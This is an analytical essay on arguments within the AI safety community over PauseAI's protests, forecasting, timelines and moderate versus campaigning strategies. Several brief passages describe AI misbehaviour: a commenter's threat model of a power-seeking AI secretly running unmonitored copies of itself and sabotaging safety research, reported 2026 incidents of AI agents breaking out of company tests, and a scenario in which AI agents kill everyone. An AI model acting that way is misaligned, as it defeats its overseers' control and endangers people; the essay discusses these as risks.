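Jacobine thought that people who blockaded an office and talked about extinction would look like a caricature of doomsayers and convince no passer-by. When kyriacos answered that the public wanted AI to slow down, another user objected that people may want this for reasons unrelated to extinction. Jacobine's evidence was mostly social media comments on news of the protests, which are a poor guide to what passers-by think. Jacobine also complained that the field had no scientific consensus, and Colbourn replied by comparing its state to that of climate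 science in 1988, when the researcher James Hansen testified to the US Senate. Elmore asked how people thought such a consensus comes about, and said that acting as if the issue matters is part of the process.

One critic called the protests an empty threat because only about a dozen people came, and advised PauseAI to set extinction aside and recruit people angry about lost jobs and plagiarism. As evidence that PauseAI was bad at its work, the critic cited an "abysmal" press release. Another user pointed out that the release came from Stop AI. A third found one person listed on both groups' websites.

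A LessWrong commenter argued that PauseAI's theory of change seems to need an accident that frightens the public and still leaves time to act. But a power-seeking AI might harm nobody at first. It might secretly run unmonitored copies of itself inside the AI company and sabotage the safety research there, neither of which would prompt mass protests. Joseph Miller of PauseAI instead expected people to become alarmed when they realised that AI was about to take their jobs.

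### Conduct and reputation

Abramovitch also accused PauseAI of "juvenile stunts" that made the whole field look less serious. He said its protesters called Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, evil. When asked for evidence, he posted the first protest video he found in a search. Søren Elverlin replied that it did not show anyone from PauseAI calling either man evil, and Abramovitch conceded he might have misremembered. The marchers had chanted that OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral each "sucks", and that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were reckless. Abramovitch maintained that his charge was "directionally correct". Ben West, who had organised the forum's debate on a pause in 2023, found "reckless" rather tame for a protest. Abramovitch could document only rude chanting at one march. It is fair to ask whether such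 chants put off the people PauseAI needs, but neither he nor West had evidence on it.

Embarrassment also kept people away. One LessWrong member who supported PauseAI US admitted to feeling silly each time they defended it in public. Marching carries none of the prestige that the community gives to research and long policy reports.

The LessWrong post *Don't Associate AI Safety With Activism* made the fullest case for keeping the field apart from protest. Its writer shared PauseAI's goal and had found its members good and thoughtful, but wanted them to change nearly everything they did. The post argued that people increasingly see activists as "defect-bots", a game theory term for players who always betray whoever they deal with, because activists have damaged works of art, blocked roads, lied about opponents and even celebrated killings. The writer stressed that PauseAI does none of this,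 but argued that its slogans, symbols and pickets look like those of groups that do, so the public will come to distrust arguments about AI safety as well.

This argument depends on lawful protest repelling more people than it attracts, and the writer offered no survey or experiment showing that it does. One commenter replied, "Huge if true". If the argument were sound, every other cause should also give up peaceful marches, including causes that marches have helped. Another LessWrong member held a milder view and planned to stay on the "sensible" side, at a public distance from the activists, but did not want them to stop.

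### Access to companies and officials

People who worked on policy feared losing influence. An anonymous poster on the Effective Altruism Forum compared AI policy to a professional football game in which a beginner tries to join a team that has trained together and is scoring goals. The players then have to spend their energy guarding against the beginner's mistakes. The poster added that PauseAI had nobody with experience in Washington and its money would probably do more if it paid for two people with good contacts there.

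Colbourn answered that the professionals had no strikers on the pitch and that many of them were colluding with the other team. The poster called this completely false but could not say more, and Colbourn replied that the secrecy was part of the problem. Private lobbying may well have been achieving something, but outsiders could not judge successes that the lobbyists would not describe. The two sides were closer on the need for contacts. Colbourn thought it was hard to find experienced people willing to commit fully to a pause.

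Several people on LessWrong argued that AI safety has little political influence and can use it up. Making a demand that governments will refuse, they said, makes it easier to ignore everything else the field says. One of them preferred to press companies to adopt control measures, which are safeguards meant to prevent harm even from an AI that is working against its makers. Another thought that people who ask for a pause and are refused lose the chance to ask for anything smaller.

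One campaigner blamed these objections on researchers' wish to stay on good terms with the companies, since the researchers had trained for technical safety work and it carried the most status. That may explain why the objections were popular, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. The campaigner also answered the objections directly, arguing that a public demand for a pause widens the range of policies politicians will consider, which helps measures well short of a pause.

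### Other work, and Miller's reasons for joining

Researchers could also say that their existing work was more useful than campaigning. One commenter on LessWrong wrote that catastrophe is not certain even without a slowdown, and that many people's work reduces the risk whether or not a slowdown comes. The commenter concluded that most of these people should not give up that work to campaign for a slowdown.

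Miller had answered a version of this in the spring of 2024, when he explained on the Effective Altruism Forum why he had joined PauseAI. He was asking researchers to give a couple of hours every few months, not to change careers. Some said protesting was not their comparative advantage. Miller replied that the main skill required is a willingness to do something odd, and that one more person makes a large difference when the crowds are so small.

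He put the chance that OpenAI's GPT-5 would cause human extinction at about 1 in 10,000, and would have accepted that risk for AI's benefits if a pause followed. He wanted to prevent GPT-6. Few alignment researchers expected to have reliable methods in time for it, so he thought the world needed a backup plan. He favored protest because it required no new ideas and nobody's permission, and because hardly any ordinary people cared deeply about getting more powerful AI.

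A reader calculated that a 1 in 10,000 risk to eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths, and found it wild that Miller would accept that. Another commenter was content for AI development to continue until the chance of doom passed one in three. The two thresholds are not quite comparable, because Miller's applied to each new model and the commenter's covered several kinds of disaster, but they differ by a factor of more than 3,000. People with such different thresholds can disagree about whether to protest even if they agree on every forecast.

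Miller wanted AI protesters to become like the sugar lobby. He quoted a politician who made a rude joke about the sugar industry to a lobbyist, then got calls for five weeks from constituents who made pumps or boxes for the industry. Those callers had jobs to protect, but in 2024 few people had yet lost anything to AI. Miller expected this to change, and the small protests were meant to build an organisation that would be ready when it did.

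The commenter with the one-in-three threshold had attended the protest at Meta in 2023 and was still unsure whether going had been a good decision. He might go to another if the protesters made reasonable demands about catastrophic risks and did not complain much about jobs or copyright. Miller replied that people who will march only beside reasonable, well-informed people who agree with them will only attend small marches. He said that most people worry more about their work than about extinction, and that a movement could either insist on high standards of reasoning and find recruiting ten times harder, or welcome people with other complaints. He was unsure about this and asked for opinions.

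Miller himself raised the main objection, that a large movement that misunderstands the problem may pull away from its founders' aim at a critical moment. He doubted this would happen because he thought a pause would answer most people's concerns about AI. Jacobine's criticism of coalitions is a good reason to doubt that a pause would do so. An illustrator whose work has been copied would gain almost nothing from a limit on the largest models, and the ban on image generators that might help them would do almost nothing about extinction.

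A commenter named Rudolf thought the danger greater than Miller did. He cited environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power, a familiar example, and to genetically modified crops, and thought both had harmed their own goals. He preferred the example of RAND, the American think tank whose sober analysts had influenced nuclear strategy. Miller answered with some of the successes Elmore had cited and with the campaign against American XL Bully dogs. He also noted that careful people had warned about pandemics long before Covid and governments had failed to act. Both men chose examples that suited them. Rudolf made a better point about reversibility when another participant said that people could support PauseAI now and stop if circumstances changed. He replied that supporters can withdraw but cannot shut down the movement they have helped to build.

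### How much silent agreement there was

Leahy and Gabe complained about people who privately wanted a stop but publicly asked for less. They based this complaint on conversations with investors, business peers and politicians as well as people in AI safety, so it was not a count of researchers' opinions.

Surveys show more clearly how worried the field is than whether it wants a pause. The organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and the mean was 34 per cent. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, by 2033. Someone can hold these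 views and still expect a pause to make things worse, as several critics on the forums did. A commenter objected that the field contains several intellectual clusters, and named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI as two outside the main one.

In August 2025, Effective Altruism Forum users voted more directly on the speed of AI development in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*. Voters were self-selected, so the polls cannot measure opinion across the movement, but some explained their answers. Two of them had reservations about an immediate pause and were not hiding support for one. One weakly favoured moderate regulation, thought that effective altruists greatly overstated the case for extinction risk, and sympathised with a pause if AI caused mass unemployment or a major disaster. The other feared that existing proposals would already constrain AI too much.

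Earlier surveys also reached mainly people who were already committed. Almost all the effective altruists in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* were highly engaged in the movement. Cameron Berg, who worked on the surveys, said that about 80 per cent of the alignment researchers were receiving funding for their work and about 75 per cent had done it for more than a year. Campaigners accuse these people of silence, so it makes sense to survey them, but their answers cannot be taken to represent newcomers or volunteers who campaign without funding.

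Interviews give some direct evidence of open disagreement. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports interviews with people in the field about the mistakes it had made. They reached no consensus. Two of the most common answers were that the field had advocated an unhelpful pause and that it had ignored policy as a route to safety. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, later wrote that the community had increasingly split into one camp that wanted to race to superintelligence safely and another that did not want to race. That is his impression rather than a count, and his division has no obvious place for people who oppose both the race and the protests.

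People also stayed silent for different reasons. Some thought a pause would be excellent but would never happen, while others thought governments would carry it out badly and do harm. One LessWrong commenter wanted everyone with influence over policy to know how many experts held the first view, so that feasibility would be the only remaining objection. The first view fits the people who worried about political capital, and Leahy and Gabe were right that such people existed. It does not fit Barnett, the commenter who feared secret military research, or Abramovitch, who was unsure whether a pause was a good idea. They had said openly why they disagreed. To find out which group is larger, a survey would have to ask the same researchers whether they want a pause, whether they have said so in public and, if not, why.

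## 2025: the charge that research and forecasting take the place of action

Campaigners thought so many worried people stayed away because the research community had come to treat analysis as a response to the danger rather than only a way of thinking about it. A sympathetic commenter on one of Elmore's posts wrote that the forum's habits of "finding cruxes" (the points on which a disagreement depends) and "updating priors" had become a substitute for effective political action.

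No campaigner set this out formally, but pieced together from several posts the argument runs as follows:

1. The danger from AI is near.
2. People already know enough to act on it.
3. Further analysis will not change what anyone should do.
4. Those who go on analysing have reasons of career and standing to continue.

The claim about careers can explain why unnecessary analysis would continue, but it can't show that the analysis is unnecessary, because people who do research for selfish reasons may still do useful research.

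Some campaigners make a milder case. In *Explaining the Joke*, a PauseAI organiser told people who are good at deep analysis to carry on with it, and asked only that they stop sneering at activists. Like Elmore, the organiser wanted the groundwork laid before a serious accident. The essay also explains what a short pause would achieve. It argues that even a five-minute pause, if international and enforced, would require a treaty, inspectors, governments willing to give up some sovereignty, and voters who cared enough to demand it, and that a world with these things would be far better placed to make good decisions. This is a good defence of campaigning, but somebody would still have to work out how the inspectors could do their job.

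### Elmore and the forecasters

Campaigners have written little about forecasters in particular. The main statement is Elmore's *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), which argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close. She wrote that a plan that has to change whenever a forecast moves is too fragile, whereas a pause makes sense whether AI advances quickly or slowly. She had watched people abandon projects that might do most good in 2029 for faster and worse ones, as if nothing counted after the median date. A forecaster's median date leaves an even chance that the event will not have happened by then. She suspected that people kept discussing timelines because it felt like a game with a right answer.

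Elmore made an exception for AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had just published. In it, AI agents create smarter and smarter versions of themselves and, in one ending, kill everyone by mid-2030. She thought such work could be useful for outreach.

Several researchers agreed with part of her complaint. Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, thought people talked about timelines far too much, though he said it mattered whether advanced AI was two, five or twenty years away, or much further off. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in response to the scenario, a writer who expected humans to lose control in 2028 rather than late 2027 said that "nitpicking at that scale hardly matters". Another commenter compared arguments over dates to the doubts that tobacco and fossil-fuel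 companies had used to delay regulation.

The most detailed objection came from forum member tlevin, who listed decisions that depend on when the most important choices about AI will be made. If those choices come during the current US administration, campaigners need to influence different people than if they come later. If they are ten years away, few of the people making them will remember what anyone said in 2025, so public statements now are worth less than research or training. Donors have to decide whether to spend now or save, and students have to decide whether there is time for a doctorate. Another member, calebp, added that a pause campaign itself needs to know whether a frightening accident is likely while people can still respond.

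Elmore replied that she and tlevin differed mainly over who needed convincing. She thought officials would listen once the public was worried, and that forecasts lead people to quibble over dates. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours said he wrote about timelines for readers outside the community, most of whom had never encountered the arguments. One critic feared that such readers would include investors, who would put more money into AI. Ben West, who had recently published a paper on the subject, had shared this fear, but in his experience people who came to take short timelines seriously nearly always came to care about the risk too. This was his impression of the people who contacted him, but Elmore had no evidence against it.

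*Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin*, an earlier forum discussion, had already raised the worry that a forecasting contest would draw people away from finding solutions. A forecaster replied that putting probabilities on beliefs exposes bad ones, and that estimates of nuclear risk in October 2022 had affected some people's decisions.

Analysis could attract money. In 2022 the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency company FTX financed, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work on the future of AI. The largest prize was more than three times the $440,000 that Elmore later gave as PauseAI US's annual budget. But the fund wanted work that would test the assumptions behind its own grants, so the analysis was meant to inform its decisions. FTX then went bankrupt, and Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the prizes would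 very probably never be paid.

### How the forecasts have fared

If forecasts were usually wrong, they would be a poor reason to delay anything. Opinion on when advanced AI will arrive has moved a long way. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalled in the first post of her Substack that in 2016 a writer had needed 8,500 words to justify a more than 10 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2036.

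A later forecast, Bio Anchors, was based on the computing power of brains and had a median of 2050. Yudkowsky has called that date crazy in hindsight. A LessWrong commenter replied that the forecast also gave about a 25 per cent chance by 2040. Even if Yudkowsky's own median in 2021 had been 2040, he would have put that chance at 50 per cent, which the commenter considered almost no difference in this field. Yudkowsky, like Elmore, thinks the exact date matters little to the case for stopping.

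AI 2027 so far appears to have erred in the other direction. By January 2026, its authors expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and put superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work, said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and that the authors' timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published it.

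Kokotajlo's remark makes sense because the most likely single year can come well before the median. MIRI's writer pointed to forecasts on two prediction sites that peaked around the end of 2027 but had a median of 2031. A reader who saw only the scenario's title could easily miss this. The year in the title has also not arrived yet, and a revision made before most of the models of 2026 existed can't settle whether the forecast was right.

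Critics also examined the method behind the forecast dates. One went through the code for the model used to forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to make several changes. A defender of the scenario described the model as a check on a view reached by other means, and admitted that parts of it might have seemed more objective than they were.

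Jacobine, who had criticised PauseAI the year before, thought most such forecasts were determined by a few large assumptions, such as whether AI could improve its own software fast enough to cause explosive progress. Jacobine therefore considered refining the smaller estimates largely a waste of time and thought the large assumptions needed more research. This is a better criticism than Elmore's because it identifies which analysis to stop and which to do instead.

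Not all informed people think the danger is near. Ege Erdil, who works on forecasts of AI automation, expected it to take about 35 years for the economy to grow by more than 5 per cent a year for several consecutive years. But campaigners don't need everyone to agree on an early date, because a substantial chance of catastrophe within a decade would justify preparing. The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke out of company tests, made that chance harder to dismiss.

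### Whether people know enough to act

In the discussion under her post, Elmore said that the exact level of risk mattered little once someone's p(doom), their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, was above about 5 per cent. The reasoning is sound. Suppose a voter would support a pause at any risk above 5 per cent and now puts the risk at 20. A study that changed her estimate to 15 or 30 would not change her position. She should wait for more research only if it might lower her estimate below 5.

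This works for people whose decision depends on the total risk. Barnett's decision depended on how much of the risk a pause would remove, and his threshold was about 10 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 5 per cent can't expect any pause to meet that threshold. Someone who puts it at 30 per cent would need a pause to remove a third of the risk. The difference between 5 and 30 per cent therefore matters a great deal to a person like Barnett, who also needs an estimate of how well a pause would work.

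David Kristoffersson, another commenter, objected that the right safeguards depend on what kinds of AI companies build. He thought that teaching a system human values was proving easier than early researchers had feared, while checking that a much more intelligent system is acting in our interests remained hard. Elmore replied that nobody knew enough to plan in such detail, so the best anyone could do was to slow development and put it under democratic control. Michael Dickens agreed, arguing that a plan has to work even when the forecast behind it is wrong. He thought an international slowdown would work in more possible futures than anything else.

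Kristoffersson also asked about the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that a pause would do far more good later, when AI was speeding up its own development, and that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, might use up the chance for a later one. Shulman was more favourable to a binding agreement among the great powers. Elmore again dismissed the idea of timing a pause, and argued that a campaign gains influence by using it. Will Aldred supported her by citing the researcher Evan Hubinger, who noted that American presidents who get laws through Congress find later laws easier to pass. But those presidents had succeeded, and a campaign that asks for a pause and fails to get one may not become stronger in the same way. If Shulman is right about timing, campaigners need the kind of forecasts that Elmore thought unhelpful.

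Both sides can cite the state of safety research in support of their position. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety researchers have an unusually hard task because they must show that a system will not do something dangerous even when provoked. In his pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limits or remaining risks, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was tiny and had only one reader, and Navaie calculates that the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. He concludes that the research needs stricter standards. A campaigner could reply that companies should not build stronger systems on the strength of unchecked claims. Both conclusions are reasonable, and they are compatible.

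### The research that campaigners use

Campaigners rely on research themselves. PauseAI takes its risk figures from surveys, and Elmore started organising because of poll results.

It is harder to show that research changed a law. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of US senators published a plan for AI policy that included a section on guarding against its risks. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, took this as a sign that the field had become politically relevant, but the plan was still far from becoming law. Shulman had welcomed the rule in Biden's executive order that companies must report on the training of powerful new models, but Trump later rescinded the order. Even if research helped to win that rule, it could not protect it, as Elmore would have predicted for a policy without public support.

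Past usefulness doesn't prove that the next study is worth doing either. PauseAI needed one good survey of AI researchers, and a fifth might add little. Some further research could still be politically useful. One forum writer thought there was time to build a scientific consensus strong enough to justify technical standards, as happened slowly with tobacco and the climate. The field may have made such a consensus harder to build. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. If so, they have more need of research that outsiders will trust than of another forum debate about AI timelines.

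### How long a movement needs to grow

Elmore said her example of people who gave up slow projects came from PauseAI itself. Some members thought protests and local organising took too long, and that the group should try to go viral on social media. A forecast helps to decide whether they were right.

Suppose a movement begins in January 2026 with 120 dependable supporters, which is Miller's rough count for PauseAI UK, and needs 100,000 before a government will listen. The target is invented. If the movement grows at a steady rate, it must double about 9.7 times, because

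120 × 2^9.7 ≈ 100,000.

The table compares two deadlines, the end of 2027 (the date in the AI 2027 scenario) and the start of 2034 (the year the scenario's team later gave for superintelligence).

| Time to double | Reaches 100,000 | Supporters at the end of 2027 | Supporters at the start of 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Late 2030 | 1,920 | Target already passed |
| 1 year | Autumn 2035 | 480 | 30,720 |
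| 2 years | 2045 | 240 | 1,920 |

A change in the forecast can change what campaigners should do, even if their demand stays the same. The movement would have to double every two and a half months to meet the 2027 deadline, but only every ten months to meet the 2034 one. Members who expect the 2027 date therefore have good reason to doubt that local chapters can grow into a mass movement in time, while those who expect 2034 have good reason to start building chapters at once.

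Elmore answered that protests do good while they are still small, partly by attracting attention online. *Explaining the Joke* suggests another reason size might matter less. It estimates from interviews that five to ten personal letters can shift a legislator who has no settled view on a new issue. At ten letters per legislator, 480 people who each wrote one letter could reach 48 legislators, provided they lived in the right districts. The evidence is thin, but if the estimate is right, 100,000 is the wrong target for a campaign with little time.

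Real movements also grow in bursts. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected only 4 per cent of Americans to name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027, even in a scenario where it had become extremely dangerous. This was partly because companies would keep the most frightening abilities secret. Climate change had scored 1 per cent in the poll the month before they wrote. A campaigner who believes this forecast shouldn't count on the public becoming alarmed without prompting.

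Both Elmore and *Explaining the Joke* cite the end of slavery as a precedent. In Britain, twelve men formed a committee against the slave trade in 1787. They had wide support by 1792, when hundreds of petitions had reached Parliament, but Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807, and slavery itself continued in the colonies for decades more. If a campaign that began with PauseAI in May 2023 also took 20 years, it would win in 2043. One case can't show how long another campaign will take, and the war with France slowed the abolitionists down. But the 15-year gap between popular support and the law is a reason to think the table is optimistic.

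### Careers, standing and courage

In June 2025 Elmore wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the movement had "a serious courage problem". She said she saw fear in people's eyes at the thought of opposing the AI companies, and that many of them cared more about belonging to a tech elite than about what happened to the world. Around the end of the year she wrote that she no longer considered herself an effective altruist. She now argued that demands for rigour let people feel virtuous while they avoided the question of a pause. She also complained that effective altruists had stayed away from her protests and then dismissed the protests for drawing small crowds.

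Some people with direct experience agreed with her. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI said the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that doing so might kill everyone. He said he had struggled with this himself, and thought money and peer pressure influence even people who believe they are immune. A technical researcher wrote that the policy professionals he met were "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause.

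Forecasting can also lead to profitable work. Three people left an organisation that did forecasting and tested AI models, and founded a company. *casebash's Shortform* complained that they were using what they had learned at the organisation to "cash in on the AI boom".

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues, describes the setting in which such pressures could work. It covers four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these activities strengthen one another, because the same circle that produces the knowledge also recruits and advises the people who will produce more of it. They begin with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings on safety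 papers the forums recommend. Someone like her would risk her friendships and career if she decided that her employer should stop building the models.

But Ahmed and her colleagues asked how the community sustains itself, not why its members avoid protests. Their account of people whose moral convictions and claims to knowledge have fused fits sincere believers at least as well as careerists. Ahmed's complaint also differs from Elmore's, which is that the community's members are not urgent enough. Computer Says Maybe's *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* summarises Ahmed's view that the community keeps itself going by reproducing its own sense of urgency.

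In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a prominent researcher who had worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic. In a long post explaining his decision, he said that the technology such companies were building had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore called him a sellout and his post "grade A cope". A journalist who interviewed her that winter had at first felt some sympathy for Carlsmith, but said her verdict made him wonder whether he had been too forgiving. Carlsmith is a poor example of someone who analyses instead of acting, however, because joining Anthropic was itself an action, and one that Elmore thought harmful.

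One reader of Elmore's post about leaving effective altruism offered a simpler explanation for the quarrel: people disagree about how well a pause movement would work, how much useful safety work they can do inside AI companies, and how likely a catastrophe is. Because these questions are hard, the reader argued, reasonable people will probably answer them differently, and someone can disagree with Elmore without being a coward. Elmore thought the disagreement went deeper, partly because she believed the companies quickly win over anyone who tries to change them from within.

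Her judgements of individuals were not always reliable. When one commenter told her that her tone was driving away possible supporters, she accused him of threatening not to care about the problem. Someone who knew him answered that he had helped on a project arguing for grassroots lobbying of Congress, and was the kind of person she should want to hire. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Liron Shapira, a sympathetic interviewer whom she has also criticised, objected to her habit of psychoanalysing people but credited her with bringing uncomfortable truths into the open.

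The forum's users were also less hostile than Elmore believed. One pointed out that readers had mostly given her AI posts high scores, and that PauseAI US had done very well in the forum's 2024 vote on where to donate, although it narrowly missed receiving money. Elmore answered that these voters were younger and less involved, and that the opposition came from the people in the San Francisco area who worked directly on AI.

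Another reader asked her what PauseAI US had achieved and at what cost, and why she was so confident in its approach if she had no numbers. These were fair questions, and campaigners can ask similar ones of researchers who join AI companies. Those researchers could report how many releases they have delayed, which dangerous behaviours they have removed, and how far their work has helped their employers build and sell stronger models.

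## Autumn 2025: hunger strikes and the argument between moderates and campaigners

Campaigners often say that researchers who deal with AI companies end up thinking like them. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, agreed that this happens, but argued that such work also makes a person think more carefully than campaigning does. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which designs safeguards and tries to persuade the companies to adopt them. He called people like himself moderates, because they look for cheap measures a company might accept and try to enlarge its safety budget a little. He used the term radicals for those who want costly restrictions on AI, and gave PauseAI and MIRI as examples.

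### How an audience shapes an argument

Shlegeris spends much of his time trying to persuade company staff who know the technology and their own employers well. If he bluffs, they notice and think less of him. They attack the weak parts of his arguments, and he has to find better evidence or give those parts up. He can admit doubts without losing his audience, because they were already willing to listen. His requests are specific, so he can see whether anyone acts on them. He expects some of these conversations to change his mind.

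Campaigners speak to voters, officials and journalists who mostly know little about AI and give it little time. These listeners rarely catch mistakes, so campaigners face few consequences for them in their daily work. Striking, confident claims also get more attention than careful ones. Campaigners need allies who joined for other reasons, which makes it awkward to correct those allies in public. Because their aims are so broad, campaigners seldom learn whether anybody acted on what they said, and politicians can fool them by pretending to agree. Shlegeris thought that many campaigners had become sloppy and repeated their side's slogans. Miles had feared something similar in 2023, but Shlegeris explained more fully how it might happen.

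Shlegeris didn't claim that better habits of thought prove the moderates' strategy right. He thought that working inside an AI company, rather than alongside one, poses substantial risks to a person's judgement. He found campaigning promising, had close friends who did it, and could imagine doing it himself. His evidence was his own experience and his impression of people he knew, and he wrote the essay in about 20 minutes. An editor was about to email it to some 30,000 people, but Shlegeris accepted an offer to hold it back for a day because readers' comments had convinced him he should have spent longer on it.

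### Reformers and revolutionaries

Campaigners objected to Shlegeris's claim that radicals don't care how internal politics differ between AI companies. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK replied that he had thought a lot about these differences. A PauseAI volunteer who had left a career in machine learning said the group's recent campaign against Google DeepMind concerned specific broken promises about testing, and that the organisers had considered how the company's staff would feel. The volunteer admitted to missing real conversation with people at the companies, one of the advantages Shlegeris had listed.

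Other readers doubted that company staff make such good critics. They argued that staff will challenge claims they doubt, but not assumptions they all share, such as the belief that the company must keep building. Friendship adds to the problem, because it is hard to think that people you like are doing harm. One person replied that moderates deal mostly with the companies' safety researchers, who generally aren't doing harm. The objection is still strong, because campaigners most want to question the assumptions that staff share.

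One commenter suspected that moderates think more clearly because they have chosen easier questions. The commenter wrote that nearly everything on Shlegeris's list would be even truer of a physicist, and that this is no reason to work on physics instead of AI risk. Another commenter described how expertise can block an argument. In this account, someone claims that superintelligent AI could cause extinction, which nobody can yet test because no such system exists. A technical expert finds a flaw in one detail, decides that the speaker is ignorant, and goes back to a narrower problem. Richard Ngo added that large changes inside a company depend far more on alliances than on technical knowledge, so a moderate who wanted such a change would face some of the same temptations as a campaigner.

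Yudkowsky attacked what moderates had concluded. He thought people at the funder Open Philanthropy had accepted certain estimates because they sounded reasonable, and his examples were the Bio Anchors forecast and a report in which Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent. Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of several steps, and a long chain of steps tends to give a low answer. Six steps at 80 per cent each, for example, come to

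0.8^6 ≈ 0.26, or 26 per cent.

Yudkowsky said that Carlsmith had given only an 80 per cent chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. A commenter replied that the figure was the chance of strong incentives to build a narrower kind of system. Yudkowsky accepted the correction, and the commenter agreed with him that Carlsmith's report was wrong in important ways. As Shlegeris would predict, an informed reader had caught an error that a crowd outside an office would have missed. But Yudkowsky is a radical, which suggests that writers benefit from informed readers whatever strategy they prefer. Campaigners can keep some of this benefit if they continue to argue with well-informed opponents.

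Several readers disliked the labels. One pointed out that few people would call it radical to stop AI if everyone agreed it was about to kill them, so the word already implies that the danger is smaller. Another wrote that the political left had long had the same argument between "reformers", who try to improve existing institutions, and "revolutionaries", who think those institutions are the problem, and suggested learning from it. The comparison fits the two strategies better than the two sets of beliefs, since Shlegeris works for small changes yet thinks the companies are "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world". The PauseAI volunteer saw no need to choose between the strategies, because radicals can make the public more willing to listen to moderates.

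When a reader asked Shlegeris what his approach had achieved, he named the companies' research on control measures and their plans to adopt some of them. The reader thought control was an obvious idea that the companies would probably have taken up anyway. Shlegeris believed his group had made a big difference, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

### Leicht's case against a movement

While Shlegeris worried about how campaigning affects campaigners, Anton Leicht worried in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* about how a mass movement would affect AI policy. He wrote in September 2025, when funders and training programmes were starting to take an interest in building such a movement.

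Leicht expected few people to join the movement because of complicated arguments about losing control of AI. Most would join because they feared for their jobs, cared about the environment or disliked technology companies, so the movement would need a simple message that suited them all, and would then find it hard to change. The most useful safety policies depend on how companies build AI, which keeps changing. By 2025, a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of 10^25 calculations for training one model, would have been demanding something unworkable. Experts can drop an outdated proposal more easily than a movement can, because its members may see the change as betrayal. Leicht compared this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united very different people behind one demand and could not easily have led them on to another.

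Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everybody can see whether fewer people die, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Leicht warned that some apparent victories may even do harm, as when a company keeps a dangerous model from the public but goes on using it internally. He thought that members without a visible measure of success would drift towards causes with more political appeal, especially before the 2028 American election. Politicians could then satisfy them with laws that regulate AI without making it safer.

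Leicht also thought a movement would harm existing AI-safety work. Earlier in 2025, 99 US senators had voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because figures on the populist right such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had convinced them that voters were angry. If AI-safety funders had built that opposition, he argued, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as artificial. PauseAI had also campaigned against the ban, but he thought its role was too small compared with Bannon's for them to do so. He also expected opponents to blame respectable research groups for anything foolish that protesters did, particularly if both had the same funders. He preferred narrowly focused organisations such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against AI-made sexual images of children.

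In a reply to a reader, Leicht said he had no objection to citizens taking part in the debate but opposed anyone building up their participation as a strategy. The two are hard to separate in practice. Bannon's opposition to the ban was organised too, and senators still took it seriously, so organisation alone doesn't make public anger look false. Leicht's argument about capture was stronger, since PauseAI Australia already has to guard against it. He was also right that a precise demand goes out of date. PauseAI's current demand, a halt until AI is safe and under democratic control, names no model and so will stay relevant longer, but politicians can more easily claim to have met it.

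### Whether the public can follow the argument

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks experts underrate the public. When Transformer discussed Leicht's argument that November, she called some of them "very rude and dismissive" about involving the public at all. She thought the climate movement held together, despite many internal quarrels, because its members agreed on the goal of slowing and reversing global heating. She was less sure that people worried about extinction, copyright, jobs and privacy could agree on a single goal for AI, though she thought regular meetings might help them find one. Minh Nguyen, who had moved from climate activism to AI safety, feared that such an alliance would fill up with passionate people who misunderstood the problem, and gave the dispute over data centres' water use as an example.

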